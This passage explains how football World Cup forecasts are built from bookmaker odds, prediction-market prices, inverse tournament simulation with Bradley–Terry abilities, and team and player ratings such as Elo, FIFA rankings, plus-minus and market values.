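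Bookmakers' odds are likely to share a large error because some firms' prices are identical, as the Euro 2016 odds showed, and even firms that set their own prices watch their competitors and follow the same news. At the start of April 2026, Gaming Intelligence compared sportsbooks in 13 jurisdictions and found that Spain was the favourite with all of them, generally at 5.5. After France beat Brazil and Colombia in friendlies, bookmakers in France, Spain, South Africa, Nigeria and elsewhere all shortened France's odds.

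Averaging protects against typing errors, outdated prices and local biases, but not against a mistake that most bookmakers share. In 2026 many bookmakers ranked Germany only seventh, while the machine-learning forecast by Zeileis and co-workers ranked it fourth. If the bookmakers were underrating Germany, including more of them in the average would only have made the consensus look more certain.

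### Exchanges and prediction markets

A forecaster who wants a more independent opinion can look at betting exchanges such as Betfair, or at prediction markets such as Polymarket and its regulated American rival Kalshi. A prediction-market contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 16 cents corresponds to a probability of about 16%. The price is also a kind of average of traders' opinions, weighted by the money they trade. *Prediction markets are the real winners of the World Cup* (Armani, 2026) reports that 465,558 Polymarket accounts traded on the 2026 tournament, and that 201 of them made up half the volume.

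Prediction markets have much smaller margins than bookmakers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) puts the overround at about 1% in Polymarket's prices on group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 World Cup. The inverses of FanDuel's title odds added up to 1.23, an overround of 23%. How the margin is removed therefore matters far less for prediction markets.

The next table compares FanDuel's odds from 8 June 2026, three days before the opening match, with the Kalshi prices from 4 June in Sports Illustrated's *Kalshi World Cup Odds*. Under the δ model, FanDuel's margin was 20.3%.

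| Team | FanDuel odds | FanDuel, δ model | FanDuel, power method | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5.5 | 15.0% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| France | 5.7 | 14.5% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| England | 7.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| Brazil | 9.5 | 8.6% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Portugal | 10 | 8.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Argentina | 10.5 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| All six | – | 64.9% | 67.5% | 71.6% |

Kalshi's prices put the six leading teams' combined chance of winning nearly 7 percentage points higher than the δ model does using FanDuel's odds. The power method, which removes more of the margin from outsiders, closes over a third of the gap. This fits the earlier suspicion that the δ model leaves the favourites' chances too low. However, the comparison uses only one bookmaker, and the gap of a few days between the two sets of figures may have affected the result. Kalshi's figures are also raw prices, so a small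 overround may account for part of the difference.

The gap was smaller earlier. On 1 April, Polymarket gave Spain a roughly 16% chance of winning, according to FOX 5 DC's *Who will win the 2026 World Cup?* (2026). The bookmakers' usual odds then of 5.5 imply 15 to 16% under the δ model with a margin of 15 to 20%.

The prediction markets also differed from each other. Armani found that Spain's title price averaged 1.21 percentage points higher on Kalshi than on Polymarket over 200 days, and that most other top teams were also priced higher on Kalshi. Few people can profit from such a gap by buying on one market and betting against the team on the other, because Kalshi requires identity checks and serves Americans, while Polymarket's customers are mostly elsewhere. For those who can use both, fees take much of the gain. During matches, the median difference between the two markets was only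 0.4 percentage points.

The gap for the United States was 0.90 points, which is very large for a team with a 1 or 2% chance of the title. American customers backing their own team would explain it, so prediction markets probably have home biases too. The gaps also varied from day to day. Portugal was on average 0.90 points higher on Kalshi, but in late May its price was lower there. A $100 bet paid $989 on Kalshi and $909 on Polymarket, according to Sports Illustrated's *World Cup Kalshi vs Polymarket Odds*.

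Prices for outsiders remain a problem on betting exchanges. In a large sample of pre-match football bets on the Betfair Exchange, Whelan found that customers who accept offers lose more than those who post them, and that the losses of those who accept grow as the odds get longer. Title markets also tie up money for months. Betting against a team priced at 0.5 cents earns at most half a cent for every dollar locked up until the final, so traders have little reason to correct a price that should be 0.1 cents.

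Thin trading also makes prices unreliable. When Kalshi opened its World Cup market in May 2025, France's implied chance of winning was 26.6%, but a day later it was 14%. By the start of the tournament, thin trading was no longer a concern for the leading teams, at least on Polymarket, where trading in the title market had reached $1.9 billion.

Evidence that exchanges forecast better than bookmakers comes mainly from outside football. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts of American elections by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). In every state, either Kalshi or Polymarket had the lowest (best) score, ahead of bookmakers and poll-based models. State results in the same election tend to move together, so they amount to far fewer independent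 tests than the number of states suggests. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did worse, which the paper attributes to low trading volume over the six days they ran.

The forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give an exchange. If 24 bookmakers gave Spain 15.0% and one exchange gave it 16.7%, weighting all 25 equally would produce a consensus of 15.1%. Giving the exchange half the total weight would produce 15.8%. Too few tournaments have been played since these markets became large to show which weighting is better.

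## Inferring team strength from title odds

A team's title probability depends on its route as well as its strength. A team in a weak group, with the other favourites in the opposite half of the bracket, will have shorter odds than an equally good team with a harder route. Forecasters therefore have to remove the effect of the draw before they use the odds to work out the chance of one team beating another or to measure strength in a larger model. They don't need to do this if they only want to forecast the winner.

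Leitner and colleagues infer team strengths with what they call an "inverse" application of tournament simulation. They start from the title probabilities and search for the strengths that would produce them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The search needs a rule that turns two strengths into a match probability. Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparing items in pairs:

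Pr(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two teams' abilities, which are positive numbers. A team with an ability of 4 beats a team with an ability of 3 in 4/7 of their matches, or 57%. Only the ratio matters, so abilities of 8 and 6 give the same result.

Forecasters usually list the natural logarithms of teams' abilities, because the difference between two teams' log-abilities is the log-odds of one beating the other. A difference of 0 means an even match, 0.5 gives the better team a 62% chance of winning, 1 gives it 73% and 2 gives it 88%. The general level of the numbers is arbitrary, because only the differences affect these chances. Zeileis's *Who Will (Most Likely) Win the 2018 FIFA World Cup?* lists France's log-ability before the tournament as −1.917, and the data that R-bloggers uses has it as 0.887, but France's lead over Croatia is 0.629 in both.

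Elo ratings use the same formula on another scale, on which a log-ability difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

There are many ways to derive the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparisons and shows that Bradley–Terry is the simplest under plausible constraints. But this simplicity means that each team has only one number for its strength. If A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, the model makes A even more likely to beat C, so it cannot represent a team whose style troubles one particular opponent.

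### A four-team knockout

Suppose that four teams play a knockout tournament. A (ability 4) meets B (ability 3) in one semifinal, and C (ability 3) meets D (ability 1) in the other. To win the title, A has to beat B and then whichever team comes through the other semifinal. That is C with a probability of 3/4 and D with a probability of 1/4. The title probabilities are:

- A: 4/7 × (3/4 × 4/7 + 1/4 × 4/5) = 35.9%
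- B: 3/7 × (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4) = 24.1%
- C: 3/4 × (4/7 × 3/7 + 3/7 × 1/2) = 34.4%
- D: 1/4 × (4/7 × 1/5 + 3/7 × 1/4) = 5.5%

B and C are equally strong, but C's title chance is ten percentage points higher because it plays the weakest team in the semifinal. C's chance is also almost as high as A's, although A would win 57% of matches between them.

### Running the tournament backwards

A forecaster who sees only the four title probabilities can recover the abilities by trial and error:

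1. Guess an ability for every team.
2. Use the Bradley–Terry formula to work out the probabilities for every possible match.
3. Simulate the tournament 100,000 times and count how often each team wins.
4. Compare these shares with the consensus title probabilities.
5. Raise the abilities of teams that won too rarely, lower those of teams that won too often, and return to step 2. Stop when the shares are close enough to the consensus.

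Zeileis describes the search as a simple iterative local search that starts from the log-odds of winning the title. The next table shows this search for the four teams. After each round, every team's log-ability moves by half the gap between its target log-odds and the log-odds calculated from the current abilities, though other adjustments are possible. The abilities are rescaled so that A always has 4, and the title probabilities are exact, since they are easy to calculate for such a small tournament.

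| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target title probability | 35.9% | 24.1% | 34.4% | 5.5% |
| First guess: ability | 4 | 2.27 | 3.75 | 0.42 |
| Resulting title probability | 35.4% | 15.3% | 48.1% | 1.2% |
| Second guess: ability | 4 | 2.97 | 2.80 | 0.92 |
| Resulting title probability | 37.0% | 24.6% | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| Third guess: ability | 4 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 0.98 |
| Resulting title probability | 36.2% | 24.3% | 34.0% | 5.4% |

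The first guess uses the title odds as a measure of strength, so it puts C far above B and gives D almost no chance. After two adjustments, the abilities are already close to the true values of 4, 3, 3 and 1.

Title odds exaggerate the differences between teams because a small advantage in each match adds up over several rounds. Before Euro 2016, France's odds of winning the title, p/(1 − p), were about 127 times Albania's. The log-abilities that Zeileis and colleagues inferred make France only 5.6 times as strong as Albania, which gives it an 85% chance of winning a single match between them.

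In a real tournament, the search stops when the simulated title probabilities are close to the bookmaker consensus. Italy had the largest gap at Euro 2016, with 5.6% in the simulation and 5.1% in the consensus. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error on the simulated figure is only about 0.07 percentage points, so a longer search could have reduced the gap. Closing the gap would change Italy's chance of beating an equal opponent by only about one percentage point.

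The University of Innsbruck's 2022 forecast applied this method to the odds of 28 bookmakers, and Zeileis and co-workers used it again in 2026. The simulation has to follow the tournament's rules. In 2026, eight of the twelve third-placed teams advanced, and the pairings in the round of 32 depended on which of the 495 possible combinations of groups those teams came from.

### What the draw changed

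Several teams at the 2014 World Cup change rank once the effect of the draw is removed, according to figures from Zeileis and colleagues.

| Team | Title probability | Log-ability | Group opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 15.8% | −2.442 | Bosnia-Herzegovina, Nigeria, Iran |
| Germany | 13.4% | −2.486 | Portugal, USA, Ghana |
| Spain | 11.8% | −2.479 | Netherlands, Chile, Australia |
| France | 3.8% | −3.086 | Switzerland, Ecuador, Honduras |
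| Netherlands | 2.8% | −3.040 | Spain, Chile, Australia |
| Cameroon | 0.14% | −3.928 | Brazil, Mexico, Croatia |
| Australia | 0.13% | −3.827 | Spain, Netherlands, Chile |

Germany was more likely than Spain to win the title, but its ability was 0.007 lower, which gives Spain a 50.2% chance in a match between them. Most likely, bookmakers considered the teams equally good and Germany had the easier route. The two abilities are too close to rank reliably. In their text, Zeileis and colleagues put the chance of beating Brazil at 41.3% for Germany and 41.2% for Spain, but the abilities in their table imply 41.1% for Germany and 41.3% for Spain.

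Argentina's title chance was four percentage points higher than Spain's, also almost entirely because of the draw. Argentina would have won only 50.9% of matches between the two. It had an 81% chance of beating an opponent with the average log-ability of its group rivals, while Spain's chance against the equivalent opponent in its own group was 70%. Spain's group was also paired with Brazil's in the round of 16, so if Spain had finished second, it would probably have played Brazil, the favourite.

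The Netherlands ranked eleventh in title probability but seventh in ability, while France ranked sixth in title probability but tenth in ability. Among the outsiders, Australia ranked below Cameroon in title probability but above it in ability. Cameroon had about a 41% chance of beating Mexico and a 42% chance of beating Croatia, its most likely rivals for second place. Australia faced stronger opponents, with only a 31% chance of beating the Netherlands and a 34% chance of beating Chile.

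The same effect appears in other tournaments. Leitner and colleagues found that Germany and Spain, the finalists at Euro 2008, had both benefited from relatively weak group opponents. At the 2018 World Cup, Uruguay had a slightly higher title probability than Croatia (2.7% against 2.5%) but a slightly lower ability. The two would have been almost exactly even in a match, yet Uruguay had a 68.1% chance of getting out of its group and Croatia 58.7%, according to *Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* (2018).

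Euro 2016 is the clearest example because the bracket changed during the tournament while the teams stayed the same. England and Spain failed to win their groups, which put France, Germany, Spain, England and Italy in the same half, so only one of them could reach the final. Zeileis and colleagues collected new odds from the same bookmakers after the group stage and repeated the calculation. The title probability of Belgium, in the other half, had risen by almost 5 percentage points, but its estimated ability had hardly changed. Its chance of beating Hungary, its next opponent, was 73.8%, compared with 73.9% before the tournament.

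Some of Belgium's gain came from surviving the group stage. In the original simulation, Belgium won the title in 7.4% of all runs and in 8.5% of the runs where it reached the round of 16. That difference accounts for about one of the five points, and the lopsided bracket probably accounts for most of the rest. Bookmakers did revise their view of some other teams. They rated Spain moderately higher and France and Germany moderately lower, and their rating of Croatia, which had beaten Spain, changed the most.

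### From abilities to matches and rounds

Once the abilities are known, the forecaster can calculate the probability of any match, including matches on which no bookmaker has yet quoted odds. Before Euro 2016, France had a log-ability of −1.748 and England −2.209. Converting these back gives abilities of 0.174 and 0.110, so England's chance of beating France was

0.110 / (0.110 + 0.174) = 38.7%

The title probabilities alone would suggest a much more one-sided match, because France's 21.5% was more than twice England's 9.2%.

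The table shows how far five of the 24 teams got in a simulation with the same abilities.

| Team | Log-ability | Round of 16 | Quarterfinal | Semifinal | Final | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −1.766 | 96.8% | 71.8% | 48.3% | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| England | −2.209 | 91.2% | 57.7% | 32.9% | 18.0% | 9.2% |
| Croatia | −2.633 | 71.1% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Austria | −2.771 | 75.7% | 34.9% | 15.0% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
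| Albania | −3.471 | 39.4% | 12.8% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Austria was more likely than Croatia to get through the group stage, although Croatia was the better team. Austria's group contained Portugal, Iceland and Hungary, while Croatia had to play Spain, Turkey and the Czech Republic. The easier group kept Austria's chances slightly higher up to the quarterfinals, but Croatia's strength gave it the better chances from the semifinals on. Even Albania had a 39% chance of reaching the round of 16, because 16 of the 24 teams went through.

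The simulation also shows which teams are likely to meet, and when. France and Germany, the two favourites, had a 7.8% chance of meeting in a semifinal but only a 4.2% chance of meeting in the final. Even the most likely final, France against Spain, had only a 5.7% chance. In 2018 the most likely final was Brazil against Germany, at 5.5%, according to the University of Innsbruck.

Forecasters can also keep the abilities fixed and update only the results. Before the 2018 tournament, Croatia had a 6% chance of reaching the final. Given the results through the round of 16, in which Spain went out, the chance rose to 27%.

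### No new information about the champion

Inferring abilities from title odds does not improve the forecast of who will win the title. The search finds abilities that make the simulation reproduce the bookmakers' consensus, so any difference between the two is an error in the search. Zeileis and colleagues acknowledge that, about the title, "there are no new insights". If the bookmakers overrate France, or the forecaster removes the margin badly, the abilities will contain the same mistake.

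A close fit to the consensus does not support the Bradley–Terry model either. With 24 teams, there are 23 independent title probabilities, since they must add up to 1, and 23 independent abilities, since only their ratios matter. The model therefore has just enough freedom to fit almost any set of title odds. Its match probabilities could still be wrong, and only match results can test them.

The abilities can change a title forecast only when the forecaster combines them with other information, as the later machine-learning models do.

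### Draws and goals

Bradley–Terry gives every match a winner, which suits knockout matches but not group matches, about a quarter of which end in a draw. The simulation ignores draws and ranks teams without goal difference. Groll and colleagues explain that if teams finish level, the simulation settles their order with additional "fictitious" matches between them. With four equal teams and no draws, at least two teams would finish level on wins in five-eighths of groups, and in a quarter of groups the tie would affect who finished in the top two.

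An extension called the Davidson model allows for ties, as *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) notes. It adds a third term to the formula:

Pr(draw) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The number ν (nu) determines how common draws are. Title odds contain almost no information about ν because a tournament cannot end in a draw. The forecaster would have to estimate it from match results.

R-bloggers shows another solution, which predicts goals from the difference d between the two teams' log-abilities. Fitting a Poisson regression to the 64 matches of the 2018 World Cup gave

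expected goals = e^(0.213 + 0.413 × d)

Two equal teams would score 1.24 goals each on average. In the final, France's lead of 0.629 in strength over Croatia gives 1.60 expected goals for France and 0.95 for Croatia. The probabilities after normal time are 52.5% for a French win, 25.0% for a draw and 22.4% for a Croatian win. If each team wins half of the drawn matches in extra time or on penalties, France's overall chance of winning is 65.0%, almost the same as the 65.2% from the Bradley–Terry model.

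That agreement is partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for the slope of 0.413 runs from about 0.21 to 0.62, which would put France's expected goals between 1.4 and 1.8. The regression also used the results of the tournament it describes, including the final, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. A forecast would need to estimate the two numbers from earlier tournaments.

### Extreme outsiders

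Zeileis and colleagues warn that the abilities of the weakest teams are hard to estimate precisely. One reason is that these teams rarely win a simulated tournament. Honduras, for example, had about a 1 in 2,060 chance of winning the 2014 World Cup, so it would be expected to win about 49 of 100,000 simulated tournaments, with a sampling error of about 7. More runs solve that problem, and the University of Innsbruck used a million in 2018.

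The odds themselves are a bigger problem. Judging by how ability changes with title odds among the weakest teams, removing the margin with Shin's model instead of the δ model would lower Albania's estimated chance of beating France in 2016 from 15% to roughly 11%. The effect on a single match is much smaller than on the title, but it still matters. The search also cannot distinguish teams with identical odds, except by the difficulty of their draws.

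Treating team abilities as fixed causes a further error. Suppose an outsider's chance of winning each knockout match is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, depending on how good it turns out to be. Its average chance in one match is 30%. Its chance of winning four in a row is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.4⁴, or 1.36%, the same as for a team with a constant chance of about 34% per match. If bookmakers allow for this uncertainty in their title odds, the inverse simulation overestimates the chance they would give the outsider in a single match.

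### Home advantage

A host's title odds include the benefit of playing at home, and the search cannot separate this from the team's quality. France's estimated ability in 2016 is therefore its strength in matches played in France. The simulation gave France a 50.5% chance of beating Germany, so if bookmakers thought home advantage was worth even one percentage point, they must have considered Germany the better team on neutral ground.

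A host's inferred ability includes its home advantage, which causes no trouble if the forecaster uses the abilities only for that tournament. It matters when the forecaster compares the host's ability with its rating from past matches, or puts the ability into a larger model that has its own variable for the host, since that model could count home advantage twice. Bookmakers can also misjudge home advantage. If they allowed too little for it in Portugal's odds for Euro 2004, as Goddard and Thomas suspected, an inverse simulation would have underestimated Portugal's strength.

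## Estimating team strength from results and players

For the 2026 forecast, Zeileis and co-workers estimated team strength from past international matches, individual players' performances and players' market values, in addition to bookmaker odds. Elo and FIFA ratings played a smaller part.

### Past results

Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, developed the model behind the historic match abilities. It gives each team a single strength r and predicts the goals that team A scores against team B:

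log(expected goals of A) = β₀ + (r_A − r_B) + h, if A plays at home

The intercept β₀ sets the general level of scoring: two equal teams on neutral ground would each score e^β₀ goals on average. A lead of 0.1 in strength raises a team's expected goals by about 10% and lowers its opponent's by about the same. The home effect h applies only to the home team's goals in the version Groll and colleagues used for Euro 2020, but in the original version it also reduces the visitors' goals.

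The model estimates team strengths by finding the values that make the actual scores of all the matches most probable. It estimates all the teams together, so a 1–0 win over a strong opponent counts for more than a 1–0 win over a weak one. Only differences in strength matter, so the model fixes the sum of the strengths at zero.

The data cover the eight years before a tournament, with less weight on older matches:

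weight = (1/2)^(years since the match / 3)

A match played today has a weight of 1, a match from three years ago has 1/2, and a match from the start of the period has 0.16. Ley and colleagues also multiply this weight by a factor for the type of match: 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a qualifier, 3 for a continental championship and 4 for a World Cup match. A World Cup match from six years ago therefore counts as much as a friendly played today. *A hybrid random forest approach for modeling and prediction of international football* (Groll, Abedieh and colleagues, 2023) still includes the match types, but the Euro 2020 version used only the age of the match.

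### From strengths to a result

In October 2017, the model gave France a strength of 1.467 and Croatia 1.259, a difference of 0.208. Suppose that two equal teams would score 1.24 goals each, as in the regression on the 2018 World Cup matches. On neutral ground, the expected goals are

- France: 1.24 × e^0.208 = 1.53
- Croatia: 1.24 × e^(−0.208) = 1.01

Assuming independent Poisson scores, France had a 49.3% chance of winning the 2018 final in normal time, Croatia had a 25.0% chance, and the chance of a draw was 25.7%. Using the odds-based abilities from just before the tournament raises France's chance by only about three percentage points, so the two methods would have produced nearly the same forecast from entirely different data.

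The strengths are given to three decimals but are less precise than that. For Euro 2020, Groll and colleagues used 6,953 matches between 282 national teams, which is about 49 matches per team, or six a year. A rough calculation from that number of matches gives a sampling error of 0.1 for an average team's strength. If France's strength were 0.1 higher, its chance of beating Croatia would rise from 49% to 56%.

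### Why this model?

Ley and colleagues compared ten models on 4,268 competitive internationals from 2008 to 2017. They measured each model's error with the rank probability score (RPS), which penalises a confident forecast of a home win more when the home team loses than when it draws. The best model scored 0.1651 and a Bradley–Terry model with draws scored 0.1659, so the choice of model made little difference.

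The Poisson models probably did better because they use the number of goals, while Bradley–Terry uses only who won. Giving more weight to big wins in the Bradley–Terry model made its forecasts worse. Giving each team separate strengths for attack and defence did not help either, probably because national teams play too few matches to estimate both well. All ten models did best when a match's weight halved every three to four years. For English clubs, which play far more often, the best period was around a year.

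The winning model was a bivariate Poisson model, in which both teams' scores include a shared random number of goals. This allows for open matches where both teams score a lot. However, the shared part was close to zero, and the model with independent scores was almost as good, at 0.1653. The 2026 forecast assumes independence.

### Elo ratings

The Poisson model re-estimates every team's strength from the whole period. An Elo rating instead changes a little after each match:

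new rating = old rating + κ × Γ × (S − E)

S is the result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. E is the result that the two ratings predicted, using the Bradley–Terry formula on the Elo scale:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating)/400))

The factor κ depends on the importance of the match, and Γ increases with the margin of victory. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* sets κ at 60 for World Cup matches, 35 for continental championships, 25 for qualifiers and 20 for friendlies. It adds 100 points to the rating of a team playing at home when calculating E.

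If a team with 1,800 points plays one with 1,900 on neutral ground at the World Cup, its expected result is 0.36. If it wins by one goal, Γ is 1, so it gains 60 × 0.64, or about 38 points, and its opponent loses the same number. The same win in a friendly would earn it only about 13 points.

An expected result is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, so 0.36 could mean 36% wins and no draws, or 22% wins and 28% draws. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) notes that the original Elo system does not estimate the chance of a draw, so football forecasters have to add a method for this.

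### The FIFA ranking

FIFA introduced its ranking in 1993 and changed the formula after the 2006 and 2018 World Cups. Before the 2018 change, a team earned 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, multiplied by factors for the importance of the match and the strength of the opponent. FIFA then averaged the points for each of the last four years and weighted those averages 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, from the most recent year to the oldest.

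These steps caused sudden jumps in the rankings, because a result could lose about half its value overnight when it became a year old. Ley and colleagues give the example of Scotland, which ranked 50th in August 2013, 63rd in September and 35th in October.

Teams could also fall in the ranking by winning friendlies. Four wins in qualifiers, which had an importance factor of 2.5, averaged 7.5 points before the adjustment for opponents. Adding a win in a friendly, worth 3 points, reduced the average to 6.6. Poland avoided friendlies in the year before the draw for the 2018 World Cup and was sixth in the ranking that decided the seeding, so it was a top seed while Spain and England were not. The Poisson model ranked Poland 14th. Poland finished last in its group, although three matches are weak evidence about either ranking.

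FIFA's 2018 formula is a form of Elo, but *How to avoid uncompetitive games?* (2022) notes that it ignores home advantage and the margin of victory. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, tested the formula on matches played since its introduction. Adding home advantage and an explicit model of draws clearly improved its predictions, and using goal difference helped moderately. FIFA's weights for match importance made the predictions worse.

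That last finding casts doubt on the other ratings that give friendlies less weight. Teams may experiment in friendlies, but these matches still contain information about strength, and a national team plays too few matches to waste any. However, Szczecinski and Roatis tested FIFA's particular weights, so a smaller difference in weight between friendlies and other matches could still help.

Groll and colleagues use each team's position in the FIFA ranking instead of its points because the formula for calculating points has changed, so points from different tournaments aren't comparable.

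### Rating players by goal difference

National teams play rarely, but their players appear for their clubs almost every week. Plus-minus ratings use these club matches to estimate how much each player contributes to the team's goal difference. The idea comes from ice hockey, and *Offensive and defensive plus minus player ratings for soccer* (Hvattum, 2020) traces its first academic use in football to earlier work by Hvattum and Sæbø.

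The first step is to cut every match into segments in which the same players are on the pitch. A new segment begins with each substitution or red card. The Czech Republic's match against the Netherlands in September 2003 had eight segments. The first ended after 13 minutes, when a Dutch player was sent off, and the second lasted seven minutes and included a Czech goal.

A regression then relates the goal difference in each segment to the players on the pitch:

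goal difference = (minutes / 90) × (sum of home players' ratings − sum of away players' ratings + home advantage + effect of red cards) + error

A player's rating is measured in goals per 90 minutes, so replacing a player rated 0.1 with one rated 0.3 should improve the team's goal difference by 0.2 per match.

Ordinary regression does not work well here because teammates often play together. Suppose two players always appear together and improve their team by 0.4 goals per match. Ratings of 0.2 and 0.2 fit the data no better than 0.4 and 0, or 1.4 and −1.0. Ridge regression solves the problem by adding a penalty for the squares of the ratings, which is smallest when the two players' ratings are equal. The penalty also keeps players who have played only a few minutes from getting extreme ratings.

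Pantuso and Hvattum (2019), in *Maximizing performance with an eye on the finances*, added several corrections to this basic model:

- **Age.** Ratings follow a curve that the model estimates from the data. It peaks at 25 to 27.
- **League.** The model estimates a level for each league, so a newcomer in a strong league starts with a higher rating than one in a weak league.
- **Teammates.** The penalty pulls a player's rating towards those of the most frequent teammates instead of towards zero.
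- **Red cards.** A first red card for the away team is worth 1.07 goals per 90 minutes to the home team, while one for the home team costs it 0.83. The Dutch red card would therefore have been worth about 0.9 goals over the rest of the match.
- **Home advantage.** This varies by competition. It averages 0.25 goals per match and is highest in the Champions League and Europa League, at 0.41.

Recent and longer segments also count for more. The ratings for July 2014 used more than 84,000 matches and covered 60,484 players. Cristiano Ronaldo ranked first (0.317), Manchester City left-back Gaël Clichy second (0.296) and Lionel Messi third (0.286). Few people would have ranked Clichy second in the world, and his rating probably includes some credit that belongs to his teammates. Such errors matter less for a national team if overrated and underrated players partly cancel out, but a squad drawn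 largely from one dominant club could still be rated too highly.

Groll and colleagues use the average player rating for each squad. They also tried the median and the average of the best eleven, but the three measures correlated above 0.98. Before Euro 2004, the average was 0.133 for Portugal and 0.057 for Greece, a difference of about 0.8 goals per match over eleven players. The historic match abilities, 1.26 for Portugal and 0.91 for Greece, imply a difference of about 0.9 goals if equal teams score 1.24 each. Both estimates favour Portugal by similar margins, but Greece beat Portugal twice at the tournament, including in the final.

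The player ratings also help account for absences. Groll and colleagues count the players missing from the squad who are rated highly enough for its best eleven and have played for the country in the last two years. If a team qualified with these players, its results may overstate its current strength.

### What the players would cost

Nobody knows a player's market value until a club pays for the player, and most players in a squad have no recent transfer. On the website Transfermarkt, users therefore discuss each player's value using public information, and experienced members and staff turn the discussion into a single estimate. Forecasters take the average value of each squad on a log scale, so doubling a squad's value adds the same advantage whether the squad is rich or poor.

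Market value was the most important input in the machine-learning model for Euro 2020, ahead of the consensus abilities. This is evidence that crowd estimates help predict international results, but it is flawed because the model was trained on four earlier tournaments, including Euro 2004, which ended three months before Transfermarkt's archive begins in October 2004. Groll and colleagues call the values they used for that tournament a rough approximation. If the crowd had raised its estimates of Greek players after Greece won the title, those values would have contained information unavailable before the tournament, and the model would have overrated the usefulness of market value.

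Market values also reflect a player's potential, so a club will usually pay more for a promising 20-year-old than for a 34-year-old who is currently better. Pantuso and Hvattum simulated the transfers of English clubs in the summer of 2014. A club that tried to maximise its squad's future value bought players who were likely to appreciate, many of whom were not yet top performers, and ended up with lower plus-minus ratings than a club that bought for performance. A tournament lasts only a few weeks, so market values probably underrate teams with many older players.

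### How closely the estimates agree with the odds

Zeileis and colleagues compared the consensus abilities with the Elo and FIFA ratings before the 2014 World Cup and Euro 2016. For Euro 2020, Groll and colleagues rank the 24 teams under several methods, and the correlations in the last row come from those rankings.

| Tournament | Elo | FIFA | Historic match abilities | Plus-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
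| World Cup 2014 | 0.89 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Euro 2016 | 0.896 | 0.653 | – | – |
| Euro 2020 | – | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The old FIFA ranking agreed least with the odds. In 2016, this may have been partly because France, as host, did not have to qualify and mostly played friendlies, which earned few ranking points. Agreement was much closer in 2021, after FIFA had adopted an Elo formula. It may also have been closer because Euro 2020 had no single host whose odds included home advantage throughout the tournament.

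The sources can correlate highly without confirming each other independently, because bookmakers can look up Elo ratings and market values like anyone else. Ley and colleagues say bookmakers also use advanced models of their own. If an error in the ratings misled the bookmakers too, the two would agree and both be wrong.

### Where they disagree

In 2014, the odds rated Argentina and Belgium much higher than Elo did. Zeileis and colleagues suggest that Argentina benefited from playing in a neighbouring country, which a rating based on past matches does not account for. For Belgium, they suggest "momentum" after the team qualified impressively.

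Both explanations are plausible, but there are others. Argentina has many supporters around the world, and their bets could have shortened its odds. Belgium had a young team whose players were becoming established at leading clubs, so player ratings or market values might have reflected its improvement earlier than Elo. Argentina reached the final and Belgium the quarterfinals, which supports the odds in these two cases. Before Euro 2016, the odds also rated Ukraine lower than Elo did, and Ukraine lost all three of its matches. Portugal's title at the same tournament supports Elo instead.

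Euro 2004 shows the effect of hosting more directly. Past results, plus-minus ratings and the FIFA ranking all put Spain (3rd in the FIFA ranking) ahead of Portugal (20th). The bookmakers' odds implied that Portugal was very slightly stronger, with a log-ability of 0.36 against Spain's 0.33, probably because Portugal was playing at home.

The next table shows the teams' positions before Euro 2020 for some of the larger disagreements.

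| Team | Past results | Odds | Plus-minus | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Spain | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Austria | 16 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Turkey | 17 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Wales | 15 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

Germany had the best players according to their plus-minus ratings but only the sixth-best results. It had gone out of the 2018 World Cup in the group stage, and those matches still had about half their original weight in 2021. Belgium had the best results but only the fifth-best players. A forecaster has to judge whether a team like Belgium plays better together than its players' ratings suggest or has been lucky. Plus-minus ratings cannot be used to tell, because most of their data come from club matches, where the players have different teammates and a different coach. Past results reflect how the national team plays together, but they include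 matches with players who have since retired.

Player ratings may also be less reliable for the weaker teams at a World Cup. The 2014 ratings covered the national leagues of only 25 countries. A player from another league would appear in the data only for international matches, so his rating would depend heavily on a few segments and on his teammates' ratings.

Bookmakers rated Turkey more highly than its past results or player ratings justified, and Turkey lost all three of its matches. A forecaster cannot tell from the odds alone whether such a gap reflects news, popularity or a mistake.

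Some evidence suggests that match results and player data complement each other. In *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings*, Arntzen and Hvattum (2021) found that Elo team ratings and plus-minus player ratings predicted matches about equally well, but that using both was significantly better than using either alone. In *Forecasting football match results using a player rating based model*, Holmes and McHale (2024) made a profit in a betting test against match odds, which suggests that player data can contain information not reflected in the odds.

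Brazil was one of the clearest cases in 2026 where the bookmakers' odds and the machine-learning forecast disagreed. FanDuel's odds implied an 8.6% chance of the title under the δ model, but the forecast gave Brazil only 4.7%, according to the University of Innsbruck. Bookmakers' odds were one of the forecast's inputs, so Brazil probably looked considerably weaker on the other inputs than in the odds.

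## Feeding odds and team strengths into one machine-learning model

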